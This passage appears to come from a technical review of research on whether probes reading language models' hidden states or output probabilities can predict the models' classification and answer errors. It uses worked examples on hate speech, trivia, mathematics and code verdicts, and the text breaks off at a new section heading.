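The probe may have learned to detect hateful text rather than the Llama models' errors. If a model gives nearly the same answer to every text, almost all its errors are texts that belong to the other class, so the two tasks are almost identical. This explanation is inferred from the published numbers. Sam and colleagues do not propose it or report the figures that would settle it. Taken at face value, their results mean that the models' hidden states contain almost complete information about their errors, while their label probabilities are misleading.

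### A dataset written to fool a classifier

The texts come from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained twenty annotators to write entries that a classifier would mislabel, rather than collecting posts from social media. The classifier was built on RoBERTa, a text encoder much smaller than the Llama models. Annotators saw immediately whether it had mislabeled an entry. After each of four rounds, the researchers retrained the classifier on the new entries, and the annotators wrote entries against the new version. The share of entries that the classifier mislabeled fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 27.7% in round 4.

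From round 2 onwards, half of the entries are copies of other entries with small edits that reverse the label. An annotator might replace "black people" with "the local council", or negate an attack, as in "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". A classifier that relies on certain words will misclassify one text in such a pair.

The dataset has 41,255 entries, and 54% of them are hateful. The share is 65% in round 1 and about half in the other rounds. The share was 22% in the older hate and toxicity datasets that Vidgen and colleagues used to train their first classifier.

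Vidgen and colleagues define hate as "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics", such as religion or gender. In round 1, a second annotator checked every entry, and experts reviewed the 1,011 marked as incorrect. In later rounds, three to five people checked each original entry that had fooled the classifier. Their agreement was 0.815 in round 2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4, when the annotators drew on real hateful websites and wrote subtler texts.

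The rounds also differ in difficulty. The final RoBERTa classifier's macro F1, which averages performance on the two classes, was 92 on round 1 and between 76 and 78 on the other three. A classifier trained only on round 1 also scored 92 on that round, but 63, 48 and 52 on rounds 2, 3 and 4. Evidently, much of what it learned was specific to how people wrote in round 1.

### Which texts, which prompt, which layer

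Sam and colleagues took their training and test texts from the start of the dataset's training and test splits. They do not report which rounds these entries came from. The published data file begins with round 1, the easy round, so the samples may contain a higher proportion of round 1 entries than the full dataset does.

Sam, Finzi and Kolter's appendix does not give the wording of the hate speech prompt or the layer that supplied the hidden states. It specifies only that true-or-false tasks used the answers "True" and "False". Their code is public in the *QueRE* repository (2025), so other researchers could rerun the experiment and record both details.

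The paper also doesn't report how often the Llama models were right on DHate, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. For the 8B model, 37.3% of the answers that label probability flagged were wrong, and the reported F1 score implies that it caught about 84% of all errors. If $E$ is the share of all answers that were wrong, the flagged share was $0.84E / 0.373$, or about $2.25E$. This can't exceed 1, so $E$ is at most about 45%. Pre-confidence ranks this model's answers almost at random, so the 37.4% error rate among the answers it flagged suggests that $E$ is closer to 37%. For the 70B model, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 42%. Both models therefore seem to have made many errors on a question with two possible answers, while GPT-3.5 was right 77% of the time.

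### Why the full distribution does as well

In all three Llama rows, the full next-token distribution scores about the same as the hidden states. This is not independent confirmation. A language model computes its logits by multiplying the final hidden state $h$ by a fixed matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

A linear predictor that uses the logits computes a weighted sum $u \cdot z$, which can be rewritten in terms of the hidden state:

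$$u \cdot z = u \cdot (Wh) = (W^\top u) \cdot h$$

So every linear predictor on the logits is also a linear probe on the final hidden state. The reverse is also true if $W$ loses no information, which is very likely because Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and only a few thousand numbers in each hidden state. The small differences in the table can come from the penalty on large weights, which affects the two versions differently. The close match also suggests that the hidden states came from the last layer or near it, since there is no particular reason to expect the same score from an earlier layer.

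The information the probe used therefore reached the model's output, but it was spread over thousands of tokens unrelated to the answer. An API that reports only the top five or twenty tokens leaves out nearly all of them.

### When predicting correctness is the same as detecting hate

If a model answers "not hateful" to every text, it gets every harmless text right and every hateful text wrong, so $C$ is the reverse of the label. A probe trained to predict $C$ is then a hate speech classifier with its output reversed. It can score perfectly without using any information about the model's uncertainty.

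The Llama models can't have been quite this extreme. At least half of the entries in every round are hateful, so a model that always answered "not hateful" would probably have been wrong more often than the limits above allow. But a strong tendency towards one answer is enough. In an invented example, a model classifies 500 hateful and 500 harmless texts. It flags 30% of the hateful texts (a recall of 0.30) and leaves 95% of the harmless ones unflagged (a specificity of 0.95).

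| | Model answers "hateful" | Model answers "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hateful texts | 150 right | 350 wrong |
| 500 harmless texts | 25 wrong | 475 right |

The model is wrong on 37.5% of the texts, close to the estimate for the 8B Llama model. A predictor that uses only the true label could give every harmless text the same score and every hateful text a lower one. There are 625 × 375 = 234,375 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The predictor ranks 475 × 350 = 166,250 of them correctly, because the right answer is for a harmless text and the wrong answer is for a hateful one. In 64,375 pairs, both texts have the same label, so their scores tie. The predictor ranks the remaining 3,750 pairs in the wrong order. Counting each tie as half a correct ranking, the AUROC is 0.847.

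For equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, with recall $r$ and specificity $s$, the general formula is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s}{r+s} - \frac{1-s}{2-r-s}\right)$$

The first fraction is the share of right answers that concern harmless texts, and the second is the share of wrong answers that do. If recall and specificity are both 0.80, each class has 400 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Both fractions and the AUROC are then 0.5, so knowing the true label gives no information about whether the model is right. If the model instead flags too many texts, with a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.30, the AUROC is 0.153. A probe learns the direction from its training examples, so it would reverse the order and score 0.847 again.

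Hidden states also contain the model's answer, and a probe can combine it with the label. A linear score adds one amount for the label and another for the answer. In the example, the best such score ranks the 350 missed hateful texts at the bottom and the 625 right answers above them. Because the score is additive, the 25 false alarms then land at the top, as if they were the most reliable answers. The AUROC equals the share of errors that are misses, which is 350/375, or 0.933. With recall and specificity both at 0.80, half of the errors are misses, so the AUROC is 0.5 again, even though the probe uses both the true label and the answer.

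A linear probe can therefore predict correctness easily for a lopsided model, but may do poorly on a balanced one. If the probe on the 8B model used only these two facts, its score of 0.978 would require about 98% of the model's errors to be of one kind. Hidden states also contain graded information, such as how hateful a text seems, so the probe could reach that score even if the errors were less lopsided.

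If a probe like this can separate hateful from harmless texts, an operator with a lopsided classifier would do better to classify with the probe than to keep the model's answers and predict which are wrong. Moving the model's decision threshold might also fix much of the problem.

### Why label probability ranked the answers backwards

Scores with an AUROC below 0.5 are still informative, because anyone with some marked answers can reverse their order. This turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1 - a$, so the label probabilities of the three Llama models reach AUROCs of 0.568, 0.622 and 0.635, still far below those of the hidden states.

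A tendency towards one answer could also produce this reversal. In the example, the model's usual answer, "not hateful", is right in 475 of 825 cases (58%), and its rare answer, "hateful", is right in 150 of 175 (86%). Suppose the model gives its chosen answer a higher probability when that answer is "not hateful" than when it is "hateful", and the probabilities contain no other information. Then the less reliable answers have the higher scores, and the AUROC is 0.413. This is within the range of the three Llama results, but the example doesn't prove that the same thing happened there. The dataset may also have contributed, because its creators looked for texts that a classifier would get wrong, and some of those texts may have made the Llama models confidently wrong too.

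The 8B model's outputs contained more information than its label probability alone. When Sam and colleagues trained a small neural network on the log-probabilities of the answers, it scored 0.747. The same kind of network scored 0.366 with the 70B model. This is strange, because a trained network can learn from its training answers whether higher probabilities go with correct or incorrect answers. Either the training failed, as it seems to have on several other tasks, or the relation between probability and correctness differed between the training and test texts.

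QueRE's scores of 0.79 to 0.86 also fit the idea that predicting correctness here is mostly detecting hate. About three quarters of the answers it flagged for the 8B model were wrong, twice the share among those flagged by label probability. Its follow-up questions include "Are you able to recognize inappropriate content?" and "Are you programmed to avoid harmful content?" A hateful text in the prompt may change the probability of "yes" to such questions, whether or not the model's answer was wrong. Sam and colleagues did not test this.

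### How clearly hidden states encode toxicity

The explanation works only if a linear probe can detect hatefulness from the hidden states even when the model's answer is wrong. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025) studied more than twenty OLMo, Llama and Mistral models and found that they strongly encode how toxic the input is, particularly in the lower layers, though the strength varies with the kind of toxicity, such as threats. They also found that models which encode input toxicity more strongly tend to write less toxic text.

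*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced where a toxicity probe gets its information in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The paper replaced parts of each model with a large set of features, few of which are active at once, and traced how those features affected the probe's score. In Gemma, two features in the first layer carried most of the signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong swear words and slurs.

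Removing the features that affected only the probe cut Gemma's average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that affected only the next token changed that token in every case but lowered the toxicity score only to 101.8. A model can therefore represent toxicity in a way that has little influence on what it writes next, which is what the explanation for DHate requires. However, the models in this experiment were continuing a text, not judging whether it was hateful. A model may use the toxicity signal more when asked directly whether a text is hateful.

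By contrast, a third study detected toxicity less reliably. In *Microsaccade Inspired Probing*, Melo, Abreu and Pasareanu (2025) slightly disturb the signal that represents each token's position in the text, measure how much the model's attention patterns and next-token probabilities change, and train a small network on those changes. The method separated attempts to bypass a model's safety training from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROCs on toxicity were only 0.81 to 0.91. Melo and colleagues conclude that models encode toxicity in "more diffuse, context-dependent representations".

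This result is weaker evidence about hidden states than it may seem. Melo and colleagues did not train a probe on hidden states, and toxicity could be easy to read from those states even if it has little effect on how attention responds to a disturbance. Nearly all of their accuracies are multiples of 0.02, which suggests test sets of about fifty texts, so the exact AUROCs are uncertain. The two studies that examined internal representations more directly are better evidence, and both found a strong toxicity signal.

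But a strong toxicity signal does not fully explain a near-perfect score on DHate. If the signal mainly reflects insults and slurs, as Palit and colleagues found, it should fail on many of the edited pairs, where a harmless text keeps most of the words of a hateful one. It would work better on round 1, which has no such pairs. Palit and colleagues also warn that a probe can learn the style of its training texts instead of the intended concept.

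### The perfect score needs a further explanation

For the 70B model, the hidden states have an AUROC of 1.0000, rounded to four decimal places. If about 40% of the 1,000 test answers were wrong, there are 240,000 pairs of right and wrong answers, and the probe ranks at most about twelve of them in the wrong order. The model's answer and whether it is right together determine the true label. The 70B probe, combined with the model's answers, would therefore classify the test texts almost perfectly after training on only 1,000 examples.

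An almost perfect score is hard to believe on a dataset where the RoBERTa classifier scored 92 in the easiest round, after training on far more text. A 70B model's hidden states are surely richer than RoBERTa's, but the labels are also uncertain, since the second annotator disputed about 9% of the entries in round 1. A bias toward one answer can explain why a correctness probe does as well as a hate speech classifier, but not why either would make no mistakes. The test texts may have been unusually easy, some may have appeared in the training set, or the prompt or processing may have accidentally revealed the label. The published results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

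The simplest way to test this explanation is to publish the 8B model's confusion matrix, which gives the four kinds of count used in the invented example above. The explanation would be close to confirmed if nearly all the model's errors were misses or nearly all were false alarms, and very doubtful if they were split fairly evenly between the two.

Researchers should also compute the AUROC separately for the texts the model classified as hateful and those it classified as not hateful. In the invented example, the predictor that uses only the true label has an overall AUROC of 0.847. Its AUROC is 1 among the texts classified as not hateful, because the harmless texts there are classified correctly, and 0 among those classified as hateful, because the harmless texts there are the errors. A probe that detects errors of both kinds would score above 0.5 in each group.

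To measure how much of the score requires Llama's hidden states, one could train a text encoder such as RoBERTa on the same 5,000 texts to predict whether Llama's answer is right. The encoder would see only the text, so if it also scored about 0.97, the probe's success would be little evidence of how Llama represents its own errors.

Testing on other rounds would show whether the probe has learned to detect hatefulness or the habits of particular writers. Vidgen and colleagues found that scores fell substantially on text from annotators whose work was not in the training set, so they took about half of each test set from such annotators. Training a probe on round 1 and testing it on round 4 would be a harder version of this test.

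Finally, researchers should remove repeated texts. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues explain in *Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset* that the version used in their paper contains duplicates, all in round 1. Some came from one annotator entering the same text several times, and others from different annotators writing the same text, so holding out annotators doesn't remove them all. A later version leaves them out. Near-duplicates may remain, because some annotators reused a sentence and changed only the group it named, until the researchers banned this after round 2. The data file records each entry's round, split and annotator and links each edited text to its original, so researchers can run all of these checks on the existing data.

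## Reading the model before it answers, and on unfamiliar data

On the fixed-option tasks, Sam and colleagues' models gave their labels immediately. Other systems have the model write out its reasoning first, which often makes the label more accurate but takes much more computation. In these systems, a probe can read the hidden states after the model has processed the text but before it starts writing. The probe might predict which label the model will reach ($A$), so that an operator can skip the reasoning, or whether that label will be right ($C$), so that the operator can send the text elsewhere. In one experiment, probes predicted $A$ well but failed to predict $C$. In another, which included the same model, probes did predict $C$.

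### Predicting the label before the reasoning

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict $A$. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to write an explanation and then an answer, and saved the output of layer 18 (of 32) at the last token of the prompt. A linear classifier then predicted from this vector which label would follow the explanation. In one example, the question is whether osteoclasts deposit or resorb bone. The model's explanation begins with "Osteoclasts", which fits both options, and the probe must predict the answer before the model generates even that word.

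The probe's training labels are the model's own answers, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Ashok and May used 27 datasets covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, news topics, fact verification and toxicity. They cut every multiple-choice question to two options, the correct one and a randomly chosen wrong one. For toxicity, they took equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments from two datasets published by Jigsaw, a Google unit.

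The probes were accurate on some datasets and poor on others, so Ashok and May let a probe decide only when it was confident. They set the threshold with a procedure based on conformal prediction, a family of methods for controlling how often a predictor is wrong:

1. Train the probe on one set of texts.
2. Run both the probe and the full model on a separate validation set. For each text $i$, record the probe's highest class probability $m_i$, its predicted label $\hat{a}_i$, and the label $a_i$ that the model gave after its explanation.
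3. For each possible threshold $q$, take the texts with $m_i \geq q$ and compute the share on which the two labels match.
4. Choose the lowest $q$ for which this share is at least $\alpha$, which they set to 0.9:

$$\frac{\#\{i : m_i \geq q \text{ and } \hat{a}_i = a_i\}}{\#\{i : m_i \geq q\}} \geq \alpha$$

5. On a new text, stop the model and return the probe's label if its highest probability is at least $q$. Otherwise, let the model write its explanation and answer. If no threshold reaches 90%, the model answers every text itself.

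Here is an invented validation set of 1,000 texts:

| Threshold $q$ | Texts at or above it | Matching labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 820 | 82% |
| 0.7 | 700 | 616 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 500 | 455 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 285 | 95% |

Among these four thresholds, the procedure picks 0.8, and the model skips its explanation on about half of new texts. A threshold of 0.9 would also meet the target, but the model would skip fewer explanations.

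The 90% target is for how often the predictions match the model's later answer, which may itself be wrong. Ashok and May call the result a provable guarantee, which is too strong. The theorem they cite bounds how often a set of candidate labels contains the right one, averaged over all inputs, and does not cover the accuracy of predictions that pass a threshold chosen this way. The lowest threshold that reaches 90% on a validation set may have done so partly by luck, although with 500 accepted texts, chance typically shifts the measured agreement by only about 1.3 percentage points.

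The method cut computation, measured in runs of the network, by 65% on average and by 4.7% on the least favourable dataset. Accuracy rose by 0.46 percentage points on average, and the largest drop was 1.34 points (the abstract gives the limit as 1.4%).

Ashok and May traced the rise to the texts on which the probe and the model disagreed. The model was wrong more often than usual on those texts, so replacing its answer with the probe's early prediction did little harm and sometimes helped. Such a disagreement is therefore some evidence of an error, but they did not measure how well it predicts correctness.

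They compared their system only with full reasoning. They could also have compared it with an output-only method that asks the same model for a label without an explanation and accepts the label when its probability exceeds a threshold set in the same way. The 65% saving is good evidence that written reasoning is often unnecessary on these datasets, but without that comparison it is weak evidence that hidden states are needed to identify when reasoning is unnecessary.

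### Predicting that the answer will be wrong

Ashok and May then trained probes on the multiple-choice questions to predict whether the model's answer would be incorrect, but accuracy was "consistently poor and near random". They suggest that a simple probe can use only knowledge already well encoded in the hidden states, so it cannot detect errors when the knowledge needed to recognise them is not encoded there.

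Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found otherwise. They studied six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, and read the hidden state $h$ at the end of the question. Their probe is simpler than a logistic regression. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model later got right ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and for those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$), and used the difference as a direction:

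$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. A high score means that the hidden state lies towards the correctly answered questions.

They computed the direction on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with free-text answers, and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. One comparison method was a logistic regression that used the same marked answers, but its only input was an embedding of the question's text made by a separate OpenAI model. The other was the model's stated confidence, requested before it answered. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

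| Test questions | Direction in hidden states | Question text alone | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA itself, a more flexible classifier, built from decision trees and using only the question's text, beats the direction for all six models, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90. An operator whose questions all resemble the training set might therefore not need hidden states, although a stronger probe could narrow the gap. On the other factual datasets and on arithmetic, the hidden states usually do better. One exception is the 70B Llama model on arithmetic, where its stated confidence reaches 0.913, against 0.835 for the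 direction.

The direction works fairly well when learned from 160 marked answers, and 2,560 work as well as the full training set of 48,540.

Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt required an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong and found that they had the lowest scores. Part of the AUROC may therefore come from predicting that the model will decline to answer. Ashok and May's probes could also predict this when the model was allowed to decline questions it classified as unanswerable and requests it classified as malicious. The probes made confident predictions on 15% to 83% of cases, depending on the dataset, and about 90% or more of those predictions were correct.

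### Why the two results differ

For Llama 3.1 8B alone, the direction reaches an AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.72 to 0.86 on people, cities and arithmetic. Ashok and May used the same model and also read it just before it began to write, so these two factors can't explain their near-random result. Other parts of the designs differ:

| | Ashok and May | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
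| Question | Two options | Free-text answer |
| What the model writes first | An explanation | Nothing |
| Probe | Trained linear classifier | Difference of two averages |
| Layer of Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 14 |

The probe and the layer are unlikely causes, because the trained classifier is the more adaptable of the two probes and layer 18 held enough information to predict the model's answers.

Guessing matters more with two options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It gets 80% right, and a quarter of its right answers are lucky guesses. Even a perfect detector of guessing can't distinguish lucky guesses from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.875. With free-text answers, where a guess almost never succeeds, the same detector would score close to 1. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for this reason. But guessing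 lowers the maximum AUROC only moderately, so it can't explain a near-random result by itself.

Two-option questions also remove a shortcut that a linear probe can use with a lopsided hate speech classifier. If A and B are correct equally often and the model favours neither, its errors split evenly between them. The probe then can't predict errors from the chosen option, so it has to find signs that the question is difficult.

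Still, other experiments have predicted multiple-choice errors. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained a probe at the last prompt token of Llama 3 8B Instruct on MMLU, a set of questions on 57 subjects, and it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.804. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) read six models slightly later, at the first output token, and predicted correctness on TriviaQA and MMLU with about 75% accuracy. On TriviaQA, this is a modest gain over always predicting the more common outcome, which gives 57% to 74% accuracy.

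Huang and colleagues' model answered MMLU questions without an explanation, so the hidden state they read also determined the label probabilities. In Ashok and May's experiment, the next token only began an explanation, which could still lead the model to a right or wrong answer. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that reasoning makes errors harder to predict. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from before it began solving mathematics problems. As they raised its reasoning setting from low to high, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so much of the information remained but was harder to extract with a linear probe.

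Reasoning is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, perhaps combined with guessing and evenly split errors. Researchers could separate these causes by giving one model the same questions with free-text answers and with two options, each with and without an explanation, but none of these studies did so.

### The failure on mathematics

The trivia direction barely beats chance on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may use different internal mechanisms to check factual recall and mathematical reasoning. But the same direction works on simple arithmetic, so the presence of numbers doesn't explain the failure. GSM8K problems take several steps, and the prompt asked for the final number without any working. The models got only 11% to 44% of them right.

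A direction computed on GSM8K itself correctly classified 65% to 67% of the answers as right or wrong, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. So the hidden states contain some information about errors on these problems, but not along the direction that works for trivia.

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes on models' successes and failures at mathematics, and let the models write out their working. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 across models and settings. A classifier based on the words in the problem scored 0.58 to 0.72. Hidden states can therefore predict mathematical errors before the model starts writing. But the researchers changed the training data, the type of probe and the prompt all at once, so their result doesn't show which change made the difference.

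Results for programming are similar. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a model's code for each of 444 problems will pass its tests. A probe at the last prompt token has an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 when prompt length is the predictor.

Such probes may partly detect how hard a problem is for anyone. On problems from an American school competition, Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict either the difficulty for human students or the model's own success rate. The rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success. But probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than human difficulty did, so they also detect something specific to the model.

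### Distance from a boundary between two emotions

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) used the geometry of hidden states to predict classification errors. They asked three models to name the emotion in Reddit comments from GoEmotions, a dataset with 27 emotions and a neutral label. The models were right only 14% to 21% of the time.

For each pair of emotions, such as joy and love, Choi and Weber fitted a logistic regression to hidden states from comments that the model had classified correctly. The regression defines a plane, $w \cdot h + b = 0$, with one emotion on each side. The distance of a new hidden state from this plane is

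$$d(h) = \frac{|w \cdot h + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Misclassified comments tended to lie closer than correctly classified ones to the plane between the model's answer and the right answer. A second logistic regression used the distances at all layers to estimate the probability that the model's answer was right.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting the commoner outcome | Calibration error |
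|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.813 | 77.6% | 69.4% | 0.011 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.871 | 85.7% | 82.2% | 0.007 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.822 | 80.1% | 75.6% | 0.011 |

The calibration is excellent, but the test was easier than real use. If the model called a comment "joy" and the reference label was "love", Choi and Weber measured the distance from the plane between joy and love. An operator doesn't have the reference label, so they don't know which plane to use. For Gemma, the analysis covered 20 emotions, so each answer has 19 possible planes. The operator could use the smallest distance, but Choi and Weber don't report how well this works.

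They also give no result for the model's output probabilities, which is a serious gap. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden state's entries, so the logit margin between two single-token labels is proportional to the hidden state's distance from the plane where the two logits are equal. The model already uses that plane to choose its answer, and the experiment doesn't establish that the fitted planes predict errors any better.

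### When the questions change but the task does not

When Sam and colleagues trained predictors on one question-answering dataset and tested them on another, QueRE kept much of its performance, while hidden-state probes did no better than chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' direction transferred much better, perhaps because it is a difference of two averages, which is less able to fit chance patterns in the training set than a regression with thousands of weights.

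Ashok and May's early predictions of $A$ also transferred. They tested each multiple-choice and sentiment dataset with a probe and threshold fitted to the other datasets of its kind. The average saving was 81%, and accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. These results cover only two of their five tasks, so the saving isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%. Still, a cautious system should defer more often on unfamiliar texts, and such a high saving suggests that the probes' confidence didn't fall as it should have.

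Huang and colleagues looked for signals that would still predict correctness after such changes. They compared three kinds of features: output probabilities, hidden states chosen without knowing their role in the model, and the parts of hidden states that carry a result the model uses to reach its answer. Researchers can find such a part by running the model on two prompts, copying some of the hidden state from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes as expected.

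One of their tasks, PriceTag, asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A model can solve it by comparing the price with each bound and combining the results. Huang and colleagues located the parts of the hidden state that carry these intermediate results. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, then tests an answer to a new prompt in three steps:

1. Copy the relevant part of the new prompt's hidden state into the model's runs on several other prompts that it answers correctly.
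2. Let those runs continue.
3. Count how often their answers change in the way that the new prompt's answer implies.

If the copied part reliably controls the other answers, the model probably reached the new answer by its usual method; otherwise, the answer is more likely to be wrong. Value probing, which takes less compute, trains a classifier to read the intermediate result from the same part and uses the classifier's confidence as the score.

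Besides PriceTag and MMLU, the tasks were IOI, where the model works out which of two people receives something; RAVEL, which tests facts about entities; and UnlearnHP, which tests whether the model follows an instruction. Huang and colleagues made ten changes that left the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy. The table shows AUROCs before and after seven of these changes. It uses the best variant from each family.

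| Task and change | Output probabilities | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, currency format | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| IOI, another language | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| RAVEL, another language | 0.836 → 0.908 | 0.895 → 0.808 | 0.924 → 0.939 |
| RAVEL, new worked examples | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
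| MMLU, distracting text | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer prompts | 0.682 → 0.931 | 0.940 → 0.830 | 0.919 → 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, new wording | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

The ordinary probe is often excellent on familiar prompts, but it does worse on the changed prompts in every row. On PriceTag, a new currency format lowers its score from 0.955 to 0.627. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes.

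Counterfactual simulation has the largest advantage where researchers understand how the model solves the task. On MMLU, which is closer to ordinary classification, output probabilities did slightly better on familiar questions, and counterfactual simulation led by only 0.04 after the change. Huang and colleagues point out that MMLU's subjects share little except the multiple-choice format, so they knew only a small part of the mechanism. Anyone applying the method to hate speech would first have to identify an intermediate result that the model uses to judge it. The method also requires extra runs of the model for every text.

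### A second test, on verdicts about code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested these methods on a yes/no classification task. Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B wrote programs, then judged in one word, without reasoning, whether each was correct. The reference labels came from running each program's tests. The verdicts were right 57% to 74% of the time, averaged over correct and faulty programs.

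Campos and colleagues distinguished whether the program is correct ($Y$) from whether the model's verdict on it is correct ($C$). The table gives AUROCs for predicting $C$. The first two columns of numbers cover problems in Python, C++ and Java. The other two cover transfer between LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries.

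| Model | Signal | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Verdict probability | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| | Probe on hidden state | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 |
| | Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
| GPT-OSS | Verdict probability | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
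| | Probe on hidden state | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.572 | 0.556 |
| | Value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

The verdict probability needs no marked answers, and its performance hardly changes on a new programming language. But it was never a strong signal, and for GPT-OSS it is close to chance. The ordinary probes' scores fall by about 0.10 on a new language, but they still predict correctness better than the verdict probability does.

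The advantage Huang and colleagues found reappeared only for Qwen3-Coder. When the language changed, its value probe beat the best method that doesn't use causal features by an average of 0.042 ± 0.021. The probe uses only six numbers from each hidden state, but its small size doesn't explain its success, because value probes on six random directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61. For GPT-OSS, neither causal method had a significant lead. In some of its layers, the located part controlled the verdict almost perfectly but predicted errors no better than random directions did, so a feature can determine a model's answer without containing evidence about whether the answer is right.

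No method transferred reliably between the two benchmarks. When Campos and colleagues trained methods on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, every one scored below 0.5 with Qwen3-Coder. This is the more realistic warning for an operator, whose new texts may differ from the training set in subject, style and difficulty at once.

Campos and colleagues also compared verdicts on different programs written for the same problem. In a new language, the trained methods' AUROCs on these pairs were about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.58 to 0.65 for GPT-OSS. Much of the overall performance therefore comes from recognising problems on which the model's verdicts are unreliable. For the other target, whether the program is correct, a probe given only the problem did as well for Qwen3-Coder as one also given the program (0.891 and 0.886). A moderation predictor with the same weakness might identify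 subjects that the model handles badly, but not which comments on those subjects the model had misjudged.

### What a transferable probe may be measuring

A probe that still works on unfamiliar data may not be measuring correctness itself. When asked, models usually accept their right answers and reject their wrong ones, so a probe trained to predict correctness could instead learn to predict whether the model would accept its answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines cases where the model accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

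Lu had four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors. After each answer, Lu used a separate prompt to ask the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept only the answers that the model confidently accepted or rejected, and compared the right answers it rejected with the wrong answers it accepted. A probe should score the right answers higher if it measures correctness, and the wrong answers higher if it measures the model's own assessment.

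Lu computed a direction from correctness labels alone, in the same way as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues but at the last token of the answer. When Lu applied a direction computed on mathematics to films, or the reverse, it favoured the accepted wrong answers in all eight comparisons. Lu then separated the part of the hidden states associated with correctness from the part associated with the model's opinion. The opinion part transferred both ways between the two subjects in all four models, while the correctness part did not do so in any of them.

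Such conflicts are a minority, and Lu deliberately selected them, so a probe that follows the model's opinion can still have a good AUROC on ordinary data, but it will fail on wrong answers that the model confidently rates as correct. Lu's probes also read finished answers, so the result may not hold for probes that read only the question. Where it holds, hidden states offer less of an advantage on unfamiliar data than their AUROC suggests, because a user without access to them can ask the model for its opinion.

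## When the answer probabilities already contain what the hidden states show

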